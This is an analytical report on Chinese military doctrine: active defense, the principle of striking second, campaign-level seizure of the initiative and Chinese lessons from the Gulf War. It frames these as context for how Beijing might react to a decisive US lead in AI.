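# Chinese Military Doctrine on Active Defense and Striking First, and What It Implies for a US Lead in AI

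## Which Chinese texts count as doctrine, and three kinds of early attack

Chinese leaders describe the strategy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, as "active defense," meaning that the country's overall stance is defensive but its forces may take offensive action once fighting begins. The PLA's operational manuals put great weight on striking first and holding the initiative. Foreign analysts have puzzled over how these ideas fit together for decades, mostly with Taiwan in mind. The issue now also bears on what Chinese leaders would do if the United States gained a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) so large that China could no longer resist American demands. No public Chinese text sets out a plan for attacking a rival's AI program, so any answer has to be inferred from writings on other subjects, which differ greatly in authority.

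### The Party's army

The PLA is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, not a national army. In *M. Taylor Fravel on How the People's Liberation Army Does Military Strategy*, an interview with Panda (2019), Fravel, an MIT political scientist who wrote a history of Chinese military strategy, puts this first among the things Westerners get wrong. Senior officers hold about a fifth of the seats on the Party's Central Committee. The Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA and sets its strategy, is a Party commission under that committee. The generals on it serve as Party members with military expertise, and Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs it.

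Party politics therefore affects strategy. Fravel argues that the PLA has made major changes to its strategy only when the Party leadership was united, because only a united leadership leaves military affairs largely to the high command. By July 2026 corruption investigations had emptied five of the commission's seven seats, leaving only Xi and Vice Chair Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China’s military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks*. In October the Party raised Zhang, the commission's one remaining general, to the Politburo, its top governing body, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Neither Xi nor Zhang is bound by the textbooks that officers study.

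Two institutions write most of the books that foreign scholars quote. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's research arm and a main center for developing doctrine. It has a far more central part in forming strategic thought than any American academic counterpart, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*. The National Defense University trains commanders from the rank of senior colonel upward, and its faculty write textbooks for them. (The United States has a National Defense University too, and several of the scholars who study the PLA work there, which causes some confusion.)

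### From secret guidelines to newspaper essays

The PLA has no single term for "doctrine," as Finkelstein (2021) explained in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*. Chinese officers speak instead of "operations regulations," "operational methods" and "operations laws." The regulations come closest to doctrine in the American sense because they bind commanders. In June 1999 the PLA issued a large body of them for the campaign and tactical levels of war, according to the Rising Powers Initiative, a research program at George Washington University. New doctrine for joint operations, in which the services fight together, came only in November 2020, when the CMC issued its *Guidelines on Joint Operations* as a trial version. An officer of the commission's Joint Staff Department told Chinese state television that this document binds every regulation below it. The US military publishes its nearest equivalent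 online, while the PLA publicized the *Guidelines* heavily but withheld the text. The PLA does not publish its regulations either, so outsiders cannot quote the documents closest to doctrine.

The military strategic guidelines rank above the regulations. In them, the CMC sets out which war to prepare for and how to fight it. (They are separate from the 2020 joint operations *Guidelines*.) *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, by the RAND researchers Burke, Gunness and colleagues, places them in a hierarchy between the Party's own military theory, from Marx to Xi, at the top and operational concepts and doctrine at the bottom. A guideline usually begins as a speech or report to an enlarged meeting of the CMC. It gives a general vision of how to defend China's interests, and the details of training, doctrine and forces follow over months or even years.

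Outsiders piece the guidelines together from official histories, generals' memoirs, collected speeches and white papers, and this evidence is so thin that specialists disagree on some of the dates. Fravel counts nine guidelines since 1949, with major changes in 1956, 1980 and 1993. Burke and colleagues list none for 1980 and give 2015 as the date of a revision that Fravel has placed in 2014. In the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University reports signs of another update after October 2017. When scholars have a guideline's wording, it is the best available evidence of what the Party has told its army to prepare for, but much weaker evidence of what the Party would do in a particular crisis.

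The defense white papers come next. The government publishes them for foreign as well as Chinese readers, so they are official and anyone can check them. In the 2004 paper, for example, the government gave the PLA the aim of winning local wars "under the conditions of informatization," meaning wars that turn on information networks. But a white paper may confirm a change years after the CMC has made it, and its tone is diplomatic. The defense ministry was similarly diplomatic when it presented the 2020 joint operations document to the press. Its spokesman complained of "hegemonism, power politics, and unilateralism" without naming a country. Finkelstein expected the secret text to be much blunter about the United States, which PLA writers often call the "strong enemy." A white paper is therefore good evidence of declared policy, but not of whether Chinese leaders would keep to that policy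 under pressure.

Most of the quotable material is in the textbooks, which also need the most care. Two separate series share the title *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Sciences published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The 2001 edition appeared in English in 2005, so writers cite it under both dates. The National Defense University published its own editions in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. Because the 2013 and 2020 books come from different institutions, a difference between them may reflect a change in PLA thinking or only a change of authors. A RAND team judged the academy's three volumes authoritative on strategy, in a 2015 report quoted in Taiwan in Perspective's *Peoples Liberation Army textbooks Science of Campaigns 2006 and Science of Strategy* (2015). The team knew of no more authoritative public source on the campaign level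 than *Science of Campaigns*, whose second edition dates from 2006. National Defense University faculty wrote that book, and almost all officers in the PLA's senior academies study it, according to *In their Own Words*, a translation series from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research institute.

Wuthnow, in his Jamestown Foundation article, calls the strategy textbooks doctrinal teaching materials and says that they are not doctrine "per se." He thinks their authors had probably seen the secret guidelines and based some judgments on them, which is a good reason to take the books seriously. But the books are written for students. Much of the 2020 volume's opening part is abstract and makes no specific reference to the PLA, and its new section on operations in distant seas mentions no actual location. The textbooks are also not war plans, which assign particular forces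 to particular targets on a timetable, for a purpose that political leaders have approved. They can show which ideas the PLA thinks its senior officers ought to know. However, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* warns that the strategy textbook "is not a bible" and that its influence on PLA leaders is almost impossible to gauge.

The age of the texts is also a problem, especially for *Science of Campaigns*. The 2006 book predates both the 2020 joint doctrine and the reorganization that began in 2016, in which the PLA replaced its seven military regions with five joint theater commands. Wuthnow, writing in 2021, knew of no later edition. A passage from the book on striking first is evidence of what the PLA taught its officers in 2006, but it is evidence of what the PLA teaches now only if the same idea appears in a newer text.

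Articles in military journals and essays in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, rank lowest. Fravel still picked the newspaper when Panda asked him to choose one Chinese source on strategy. The PLA writes it every day for its own members, so a patient reader can watch a theme appear, spread and become official language. A single signed essay is weaker evidence of doctrine, because PLA officers often theorize "loosely and grandiosely" about information warfare, as the Jamestown Foundation article on network warfare puts it, and speak only for themselves when they do. They may easily do the same when they write about AI.

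Repetition can also mislead, because articles that repeat the same official wording amount to one source for many purposes. Finkelstein collected 37 Chinese articles for his study of the 2020 joint doctrine, and most of those announcing the doctrine reused nearly identical official wording.

The PLA has also criticized its own theorists. In January 2026 China's state news agency announced new *Regulations on Military Theory Work*, which took effect on 1 March and whose full text is again not public. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) reconstructs the contents from official statements and a series in *PLA Daily*. The newspaper's writers wanted to correct faults that included self-directed research agendas and exaggerated results. Under the new rules, research projects need approval at the start and an evaluation at the end, and the authorities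 plan to update theory more often as technology changes. Tang also points to "dissipative warfare," a concept that *PLA Daily* discussed in 2023, 2025 and March 2026. This repeated coverage shows that the idea has backers, but not that any commander has orders to fight that way.

Scholars rely on such material despite its problems because China has not sent the PLA into major combat for more than four decades. Burke and colleagues argue that, without recent wars to study, the PLA's operational concepts are the best available indication of how it would fight. That seems right, though how it would fight is a narrower question than whether it would.

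### Strategy, campaign and tactics

Chinese military writers divide war into three levels: strategy, campaigns, and tactics. Strategy concerns the war as a whole, including whether to fight, for what political end, and when to stop. A campaign is a series of battles that large formations fight under one command for one operational aim. Tactics concerns the single battle. Chinese writers credit Mao Zedong with adding the campaign level, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2012).

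A Chinese "campaign" is roughly what Western officers call a major operation, whereas a Western campaign is a series of major operations serving a strategic objective. In a war over Taiwan, the decision to use force would belong to strategy, a blockade of the island or a landing on it would each be a campaign, and a fight for one beach would be tactics.

The distinction between these levels matters because advice to strike first in a campaign manual is meant for a commander whose political leaders have already chosen war or are about to. It does not tell those leaders to choose war. The separation is not complete, though. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* aimed to "break through the hierarchical differentiation" between the levels, which Burke and colleagues read as a call for the services to work together at every level of command. Modern weapons also blur the levels, since one missile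 strike on a command center can have strategic effects however the manual classifies it.

### Three kinds of early attack

People use "striking first" for at least three different acts.

A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power when no enemy attack is imminent. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to attack Israel, but the Israeli government feared what Iraq might be able to do some years later.

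A preemptive attack is one made in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. On 5 June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai, demanded that UN peacekeepers leave and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack. Because the definition depends on what the attacker believes, the label is also convenient for governments that want to justify an attack.

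Another kind of early attack is the opening blow in a war that a government has already decided to fight. Japan's leaders gave their final approval for war with the United States on 1 December 1941, and their aircraft struck Pearl Harbor six days later.

Prevention and preemption are reasons for going to war, and an opening blow is a way of starting one, so a single event can fall under two headings. Japan's case for war in 1941 was partly preventive, because an American oil embargo was draining its reserves and American shipbuilding would soon leave its fleet far behind. The overlap matters for reading Chinese texts. The PLA's campaign-level principle of gaining the initiative by striking first applies once leaders judge war unavoidable, so on its face it concerns opening blows. But if leaders could judge war unavoidable merely because a rival was growing stronger, the principle would start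 to work as a rule for preventive war.

### AGI and a decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary and people disagree about where the threshold lies. A decisive AI lead is one large and lasting enough to let one state impose its will on a rival. It must be both, because a huge lead that the rival can copy within a few months may disappear before anyone uses it, and a small lead may never matter on the battlefield, however long it lasts.

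A state might reach AGI without gaining a decisive lead, for instance if a rival reached it within weeks. A state might also gain such a lead from narrower systems, such as ones that could track every submarine its rival had at sea. A Chinese attack meant to keep the United States from gaining a decisive lead would be preventive by the definition above. If Chinese leaders believed that Washington was about to use such a lead to attack China, they could call the same strike preemptive.

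## Active defense and the question of who strikes first

Under active defense, China's strategy is to start no wars and use force only in response to an enemy, but its forces attack in campaigns and battles. In its 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government described this as "the unity of strategic defense and operational and tactical offense," as translated by Stevens (2026) in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*. In the same passage, the government repeated Mao Zedong's promise that China will not attack unless attacked, and will certainly hit back if it is.

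The defensive half rests on a principle that Chinese writers call *houfa zhiren*, striking only after the enemy has struck. The phrase means roughly "to move second and master the other side." Official translators have had trouble with it, writing "post-emptive strike" in the 2015 white paper and "post-strike response" in the 2019 one. It reverses a saying in a history of the Han dynasty, that whoever moves first masters others and whoever moves second falls under their control. The principle is therefore partly a boast about winning from the weaker opening position.

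Under active defense, China waits until the enemy has struck, and the PLA may then attack as hard and as early as it likes. When the PLA may attack therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as an enemy strike and who decides that.

### From luring the enemy in to meeting him offshore

Mao set out active defense in December 1936, in lectures to his officers on the civil war against the Nationalists. "The only real defense is active defense," he said, meaning defense for the sake of counterattacking. The Red Army, much the weaker side, let Nationalist columns march deep into Communist areas and then massed its forces against one isolated column at a time. Who had struck first was not an issue in that war, because the enemy was already inside the base area. Mao's 1939 line about not attacking unless attacked also came from the rivalry with the Nationalists. Active defense began as advice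 on how a weak army should fight once the enemy has invaded, and the Party only later made it a statement about how China goes to war with other states.

China's military strategic guidelines have all kept the name "active defense." In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, Fravel (2018) counts a guideline as a major change only if it requires the PLA to build forces it lacks for operations it cannot yet carry out. Three guidelines qualify, and he finds that their timing was odd. China adopted the 1956 guideline without facing an immediate threat, and chose a different path from its Soviet ally. The 1980 guideline came more than a decade after the Soviet threat became plain in 1969. The 1993 guideline was arguably the sharpest break, yet China's leaders then thought their region less threatening than at any point since 1949.

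Fravel argues that Chinese officers study foreign wars and push for a new strategy when one reveals a new way of fighting, and that they get it when the Party leadership is united. The 1980 guideline followed the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, which, as Stevens notes, showed what modern armor and aircraft would do to Mao's lightly armed infantry. The 1993 guideline followed the 1991 Gulf War, which showed what precision weapons and long-range reconnaissance could do. If Fravel is right, these guidelines changed how China would fight but did not reopen the question of whether it should start a war.

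The PLA did change its plans for where and when the fighting would begin. In 1956 it planned to meet an American landing from fortified positions near the coast. Mao overrode his generals in 1964 and went back to luring the enemy in deep, which meant giving up Chinese territory and fighting the main battles in the interior. Under the 1980 guideline, the PLA dropped that idea and prepared to hold a Soviet invasion close to the northern border. Deng Xiaoping, then the country's dominant leader, told senior officers that October that active defense included attack. From 1993 the PLA expected a local war on China's edges, above all over Taiwan, fought with high-technology weapons. When it adjusted the guideline in 2004 and 2014, it still expected that kind of war but gave more weight to information networks.

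By the 1990s, the likely enemy in PLA planning was a government in Taipei or an American carrier group several hundred kilometers offshore, and no longer an army crossing the frontier. An invasion makes it obvious who has struck first, but a declaration of independence or a fleet that has not yet fired does not. The PLA therefore had to interpret the old principle in a way that had not been necessary in Mao's day.

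### The "first shot" in politics and the first shot in tactics

The best-known interpretation is in the 2001 edition of the Academy of Military Sciences' *Science of Military Strategy*, which says that striking only after the enemy has struck "does not mean waiting for the enemy's strike passively." It adds that a "first shot" in politics "must be differentiated" from a first shot in tactics. According to the book, if a country or organization violates another country's sovereignty and territorial integrity, the injured side has the right to fire the first tactical shot.

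Under this reasoning, an act that offends China's sovereignty counts as the first shot in politics and strategy, even if it involves no weapons. China may then open fire before anyone else does and still claim to be answering an attack. The idea applies to groups as well as governments, and separatists, religious extremists and international terrorists are among those whose challenge to sovereignty could count. In the Chinese setting, "separatists" includes supporters of Taiwan's independence.

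This is a textbook, which limits what it can show, but it carries weight. In *An Accessible Window into Chinese Military Thought*, a review of the 2005 English edition, Erickson (2007) reports that the PLA used the Chinese original to educate senior decision makers, including members of the Central Military Commission. The two major generals who edited it advised that commission. The academy's own experts translated the book, and Erickson suggests that readers ask what message the PLA meant to convey by publishing it in English. One plausible answer is a warning, because the PLA could have left the passage untranslated if it had wanted foreigners to believe it would wait to be fired on before acting.

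The passage is also 25 years old. The government has repeatedly restated its underlying principle, defensive in strategy and offensive in operations, in white papers, but has never included the sentence about two kinds of first shot. Foreign writers who quote that sentence as current Chinese policy are confusing a textbook with a declaration of government policy.

### Waiting, forward defense, space and cyberspace

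The academy's next edition, in 2013, kept the principle of striking second but argued for "forward defense." It argued that because long-range weapons could reach Chinese cities from far out at sea, an army that waited at the coast would be fighting over its own ports and factories. It called for the PLA to extend the area it could contest outward from the mainland, into an arc across the western Pacific and the northern Indian Ocean. This does not permit China to start a war, but a force that patrols a thousand kilometers from home will meet its opponents much earlier in a crisis and may come under attack in places that no foreigner regards as Chinese.

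The National Defense University's 2020 edition is more orthodox. It gives the standard formula, and its new section on distant seas supports a wider reach, but it lacks the academy's explicit argument for moving the defensive line. The two may differ only because different people wrote them. The navy's behavior is better evidence of what the PLA thought about forward defense. Between 2013 and 2020, the navy sailed farther from home and more often.

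The academy and the National Defense University both treat space and cyberspace as places where China must expect to fight. On paper, at least, PLA doctrine on cyberattack became more defensive even as the PLA became better at it. In 2001 the academy told officers planning information operations to "gain the initiative through striking first," according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy*. The Chinese phrase, *xianfa zhiren*, is the opposite of *houfa zhiren* and the first half of the Han saying. The academy's 2013 edition and the university's 2015 edition tied military struggle in cyberspace more closely to active defense.

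The change did not remove the pressure to strike early. The 2015 edition, which the same university revised to make the 2020 edition, also says that "whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace will win the initiative in war." An army cannot easily do that while waiting for the enemy to strike first. On land a defender can lose a border post, fall back and counterattack, as Mao's columns did. But satellites follow predictable orbits and cannot retreat, and a force that loses them and its command networks in the first hour may have little left to counterattack with. Beijing has never published a threshold for what counts as an enemy strike in space or cyberspace, so outsiders do not know whether jamming a satellite for an hour would qualify.

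### What counts as the enemy's first strike

An armed invasion of Chinese territory is the clearest trigger for force, and hardly anyone disputes it. The next trigger, the one in the 2001 passage, is a violation of sovereignty or territorial integrity. It is much broader because China claims land and sea that others hold or also claim: Taiwan, most of the South China Sea, the Senkaku or Diaoyu islands, and parts of the Indian border. *Unravelling the Enigmatic Chinese Military and Its Idea of Active Defence*, a review in the Indian news site The Wire, complains that almost every white paper since 1998 has included the promise to strike only after the enemy, but "China's notion of its territory tends to be expansive." A country with such expansive claims can take an island from another and sincerely believe that it is only defending itself.

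For Taiwan, the conditions for using force are set in law. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 says Beijing may use "non-peaceful means" in three situations: if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, if major incidents occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted." Only the first requires secession to have already happened. The second depends on a forecast, and the third can be met without any act by Taiwan if Beijing concludes that talks are no longer useful.

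In its annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon has listed other circumstances in which Chinese officials have at some time indicated they might use force against Taiwan. One is Taiwan's acquiring nuclear weapons, which concerns a capability, while the others concern political acts or foreign troops. It comes closer than anything else on the list to a case for preventive attack. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it may claim rights over Taiwan's weapons that it would not claim over a foreign power's.

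The evidence is thinnest for treating signs of an imminent attack as grounds for striking first. The 2001 text's rejection of waiting "passively" gives this some support, as does the campaign principle of gaining the initiative by striking first. A speaker in the Hudson Institute's *China's Coercive Missile Strategy and the US Response* went further, saying that the PLA talks about both preventive and preemptive attacks, in the hope of shocking enemy leaders into giving in before a conflict has properly begun. But the speaker was describing how the PLA means to gain the initiative in operations, where "preventive" need not mean a war to stop a rival's rise. The remark is therefore weak support for the claim that Chinese doctrine endorses such a war.

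Individual officers have been blunter. Lieutenant General Zheng Shenxia, then chief of staff of the PLA's air force, thought the chances of victory over Taiwan were "limited" without preemption, according to a Pentagon account cited in DVIDS's *China's PLA Sees Value in Pre-emptive Strike Strategy*, a US military news report. Zheng was arguing for preemption, which suggests that he did not think the PLA had fully adopted it.

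Threats to China's "development interests" are a vaguer candidate for what might count as a first strike. China added them to the grounds for mobilizing the nation when it revised its National Defense Law in 2020. Stevens ranks economic and technological development third among the core interests that the PLA must secure, after the Party's hold on power and national sovereignty. But the provision concerns mobilization, not attack, and no Chinese text treats harm to development as an enemy first strike. This report later considers whether a foreign lead in AI could ever count as a threat to development interests.

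### A blockade and a blackout

Suppose that Taiwan's government calls a referendum on independence and, before anyone has fired, the PLA announces that it will turn back every ship bound for the island. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of one state's ports by another state's armed forces, so on the ordinary view China has used force first. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is not a state and that the referendum was the first shot in politics. The blockade would then be a response, and if an American escort forced its way through, Chinese officials could call that a second attack. In this case, the principle of striking second constrains China only by making it wait for the referendum.

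Now suppose the US Navy acts first and stops tankers bound for China near the Strait of Malacca, thousands of kilometers from the Chinese coast. It has not entered Chinese territory, and the trigger in the 2001 passage does not clearly apply. Yet any large oil importer would probably treat such a blockade as an act of war, and few foreigners would find that unreasonable. Chinese leaders would hardly need a special doctrine to justify force. The doctrine matters more as a justification in the first case, where the offense is political and China sends the first warship.

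Cyberattacks also blur the boundary, because it can be hard to tell who launched them. If malicious code shut down the power grid around Shanghai for a week, most people would call it an attack once they knew who was responsible. But investigators can take weeks to find out and may never be sure. A leader who insists on striking second must then either guess who did it or wait while the attacker gains the advantage.

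It is even harder to decide whether an intrusion that has not yet done damage counts as a first strike. The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* acknowledged for the first time that China has "network attack forces." It also gave a central role to peacetime "network reconnaissance," which means breaking into an adversary's networks and watching them long before any war. *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the analyst Joe McReynolds on this point. If intrusion alone counted as a first strike, both the PLA and American agencies would be striking first most days of the year. Both governments have good reason to treat disabling a network as a first strike and to tolerate mere entry. But the same hidden access can be used for spying or sabotage. A Chinese engineer who found foreign code in an air defense network during a crisis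 could not tell which it was for, and his superiors might take it as a sign of imminent attack.

In UN negotiations, Chinese diplomats have resisted language that would apply the right of self-defense to cyberattacks, arguing that it would militarize cyberspace. This is evidence against the elastic reading of active defense, because a government that wanted the widest possible license to use force would have welcomed such language.

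### No first use of nuclear weapons

China has a much stricter rule for nuclear weapons. On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, the government declared that China would never be the first to use them, at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated the pledge ever since. The pledge contains no list of offenses that would release China from it, and no distinction between politics and tactics. Even a large-scale violation of Chinese sovereignty by conventional forces would not permit China to use nuclear weapons first.

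Even the no-first-use pledge leaves some room for interpretation. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* says that China could, where conditions allowed, launch its nuclear retaliation after confirming that enemy missiles were on their way but before they landed. It presents this as consistent with the pledge, since the enemy would already have fired. Some Chinese strategists have also asked whether the pledge should hold if conventional strikes were destroying China's nuclear forces. Still, these arguments concern a known threshold, the first nuclear launch, which radars and satellites can in principle detect.

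Different people also set nuclear and conventional strategy. According to Fravel, nuclear strategy is the one area of defense policy the Party has never delegated to senior officers, and it has stayed constant, built around a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. Conventional strategy, which the officers largely wrote, has changed nine times. The contrast suggests that Chinese leaders know how to make a strict rule when they want one, so the looser wording of active defense is probably deliberate.

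### Restraint or license

Those who think the principle really restrains China can point to its history. The Party has kept it through nine guidelines, several purges and a complete change in the kind of war it expects, and leaders do not lightly break a promise they have taught to every officer for decades. The principle also leaves the decision for war to political leaders, because a general who wants to attack has to persuade the Party that the enemy has already done something to justify it.

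China's declared rule is fairly strict by international standards. *The Concept of Active Defence in China's Military Strategy*, published by the Indian defense institute IDSA, compares it with Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense. The United States has read that article as allowing preemption. In its 2008 white paper, China spoke of striking "only after the enemy has started an attack." Taken literally, that would rule out both preventive war and preemption against an enemy about to attack.

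The opposite reading starts from the fact that Chinese leaders decide what belongs to China, what offends its sovereignty and when peaceful means have run out, and no court or ally can overrule them. They have used this freedom before, calling both the 1962 offensive against India and the 1979 offensive against Vietnam a "self-defense counterattack."

Stevens, who works at Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre, adds a cultural argument. He studied Sunzi's *Art of War* and six other ancient texts that Song dynasty scholars collected in the eleventh century as the Military Classics. He thinks these texts teach a preference for striking first, by surprise and with overwhelming force, then withdrawing once the enemy has learned a lesson, and that China under the Communist Party has behaved in much the same way. He objects to Western readers who treat Sunzi as a near-pacifist because of one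 line about subduing the enemy without fighting, since most of the book is about how to fight cleverly.

Chinese officials and scholars reply that this gets the tradition backward. Officials from Deng to Xi have said that China "has never and will never invade or bully others." In its 2019 white paper, the government attributed its defensive policy to socialism, its choice of peaceful development and a culture that prizes harmony. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University argues that a rising China should lead by moral authority, which others would follow willingly, though he grants that it also needs hard power. Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences contrasts the violent history of Western nation-states with an older Chinese ideal of a single peaceful order, "all under heaven."

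The official claim is hard to accept as stated. Stevens cites a count by the PLA's own Academy of Military Sciences of 3,790 wars in Chinese history. That total contradicts the idea that China was uniquely peaceful, though it cannot show who started the wars. Stevens's own argument also has a gap. He concedes that researchers cannot establish that today's leaders draw on the classics when they make decisions, because the system under Xi is too closed. A preference for surprise is also common among armies, so it need not come from reading Sunzi. And he calls the tradition "strategically defensive and tactically offensive," which is nearly how the PLA describes itself. He and Beijing disagree mainly about whether being strategically defensive has anything to do with being peaceful.

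The elastic reading is right about the doctrine's wording. Because the doctrine recognizes two kinds of first shot and a broad notion of sovereignty, a Chinese government could fit almost any first use of force into it, provided Beijing could name something the opponent had done. The principle still requires such an act, and no published Chinese account counts a rival's growing strength alone as a first shot of either kind.

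The elastic reading works less well as a guide to behavior. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called it a mistake, but few people in China believed that. A foreign military's attack on a Chinese embassy would seem to meet any version of the test, yet Beijing responded with protests, suspended military contacts and a demand for compensation. Nor has China gone to war over the weapons the United States has sold to Taiwan for decades, though Chinese officials routinely denounce the sales as a violation of sovereignty. Chinese leaders have often had grounds to use force under their own doctrine but have seldom done so, so something other than the rule about who strikes first held them back in these cases. Most likely, they expected to lose, or to suffer too much in winning.

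## Seizing the initiative at the start of a campaign, and keeping war under control

Under active defense, China's leaders are supposed to wait for an enemy to act first, but the officers who plan a campaign follow a different principle, *xianji zhidi*, which means gaining the initiative by striking first once war is unavoidable. The PLA also teaches war control, the theory of preventing, limiting and ending wars so that they serve political aims. Keeping a war limited may require a commander to hold back when gaining the initiative calls for hitting early and hard. PLA writers have done much more to explain striking first than to reconcile it with war control.

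### Why the weaker side wants the initiative early

In PLA writing, the side that holds the initiative chooses where, when and how to fight, and its opponent has to react. Mao equated initiative with freedom of action, which he called "the very life of an army" in 1938. Translators usually render the opposite condition as "passivity," which is misleading because a passive army in this sense may be fighting furiously. An air force that spends the first day of a war filling craters in its runways is passive because the enemy has decided how its crews will spend the day.

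Mao's Red Army could lose the initiative and regain it, because it had a large country to retreat into and years to spare. By the 1990s PLA writers expected short wars over limited aims, perhaps only a single campaign long, and they thought a side thrown off balance at the start would probably never recover. *Entering the Dragon's Lair* (2007), a RAND study of how China might keep American forces out of the western Pacific, found that Chinese writers on high-technology war stressed taking the initiative from the outset more routinely than any other principle.

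A powerful enemy from far away also gains the most from delay. The United States cannot use its advantages in full until it has brought much of its strength across an ocean. The Chinese analyst Lu Linzhi argued in 1996 that such an enemy is "most vulnerable" while it is still deploying, and that a weaker side that waits for the first blow may never escape from passivity. Jiang, another Chinese writer, took comfort in 1997 from the idea that no enemy can be superior in technology, politics, diplomacy, geography and support all at once. A PLA senior colonel compared a direct contest with the Americans to "throwing an egg against a rock." The PLA would therefore have to hit something the Americans depended on before most of their forces arrived.

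All of these writers had in mind a much weaker PLA than today's. China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships and a large arsenal of accurate missiles, so near its own coast it might begin a war with more forces at hand than the United States. The argument about deployment still holds, because American reinforcements would need weeks to arrive. But the PLA also has more to lose than it did in 1996, because it now relies on its own satellites and data networks. An American commander could reason about those just as Lu reasoned about American ones.

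### Striking first in *Science of Campaigns*

The RAND researchers quoted at length from the first edition of *Science of Campaigns*, the National Defense University textbook that Wang and Zhang edited in 2000. Papers by PLA officers from the same university are more explicit about when to strike first. Indian Defence Review summarizes these papers, partly through the work of the scholar Nan Li. The officers place the best moment after diplomacy has failed and before the enemy has finished deploying. They write that a commander who sees that opening should attack "within the scope permitted by the strategic objective."

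This advice limits the commander in three ways. Political leaders must already have given up on a peaceful settlement, the enemy must still be unready, and the attack must fit the leaders' aim. A good opportunity in peacetime does not meet these conditions on its own.

Wang and Zhang recommend surprise because it can win "relatively large victories at relatively small costs." They think surprise lasts only for the opening of a campaign, so a commander has to exploit it before the enemy recovers. The PLA must see the enemy clearly while hiding its own intentions. They suggest using camouflage, feints, bad weather and radio silence, and making a formation of fighters look like a single civilian aircraft on the enemy's screens.

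Large-scale surprise may be harder than the textbook suggests. Wang and Zhang concede that modern conditions make it more difficult, and Indian Defence Review calls hiding a force big enough for such a campaign "immensely difficult." Commercial satellites showed Russian troops massing around Ukraine for months before the invasion of February 2022, yet many people in Kyiv and in European capitals doubted until the last days that Russia would attack. The PLA may have to settle for this kind of surprise, in which a government can see where an army is but misjudges what it will do.

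The meaning of concentration has also changed. Armies used to mass their troops at one point, but that now makes them an easy target for precision weapons. The university's papers recommend dispersing the forces and concentrating their effects, so that missiles, aircraft and jamming from many places reach the chosen targets at the same time. They also recommend committing a large share of the forces at the start. One suggested using as much as 80 percent of the air force assigned to a campaign in its first battle.

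The Marine Corps Association's *China's Active Defense Military Strategy* describes China as seeking dominance in information, space and air, with information dominance as the prerequisite for the other two. Aircraft are of little use to a commander who cannot find the enemy or contact his own pilots, so disrupting a stronger enemy's information systems reduces the advantage of its better aircraft. Wang and Zhang therefore advise commanders to attack a superior enemy's information, command and support systems, whereas against an ordinary enemy they should choose targets that help destroy its forces.

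Deciding faster than the enemy is another way to seize the initiative. The Strategist's *China military watch* discusses an article on how to "strike the enemy unprepared," which divides combat into detection, judgment, decision and action. The side that completes this cycle faster leaves the other no time to react. On this view, an army can be surprised even when it knows it is at war, if attacks come faster than its staff can understand them.

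Later evidence suggests that the principle has lasted. McCauley's *People's Liberation Army* reports that the Academy of Military Sciences updated the army's campaigns in a 2013 book, giving more weight to information operations and to precision strikes that paralyze the enemy. *The Chinese Way of War* (Thomas 2020) relays one Chinese author's advice that "once the armed conflict is inevitable," commanders should spare no effort to gain the strategic initiative. Shugart (2024) told a US congressional commission that Chinese doctrine still favors "operational suddenness" against a powerful enemy, to seize the initiative "in one blow."

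### Iraq's five-month wait

The 1991 Gulf War gave these ideas much of their urgency. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United States and its partners spent the next five and a half months moving troops, aircraft and supplies into Saudi Arabia. They brought in more than half a million American troops, and Iraq made no serious attempt to stop them. The air campaign began on 17 January 1991 and quickly wrecked Iraq's air defenses and command network. Iraq's army had many Chinese weapons, including 1,500 tanks, so the PLA was watching equipment much like its own.

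That defeat shaped how China later built its forces, and Chinese analysts also drew a lesson about timing from it. Lu blamed Iraq for "passive strategic guidance" and thought it had missed a chance to change the outcome by attacking during the buildup. Jiang agreed that the deploying forces had been a target. Li, another Chinese writer, argued in 1995 that such a long buildup exposed an enemy's supply lines, and that cutting them might make the enemy collapse without a battle.

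This view has some merit. American officers worried in August 1990 that the first lightly armed paratroopers in Saudi Arabia could not have stopped an Iraqi armored attack. But a successful attack on them would not have ended the war, and it might well have made the United States more determined to win. As long as Iraq's leaders hoped to keep Kuwait without a fight, or to get out on tolerable terms, an attack would also have ended that hope. The RAND researchers similarly note that Iraq again did nothing against a long American buildup in the winter of 2002–2003, when war was nearly certain, and that striking first is much less attractive if leaders think they can still avoid or contain a conflict.

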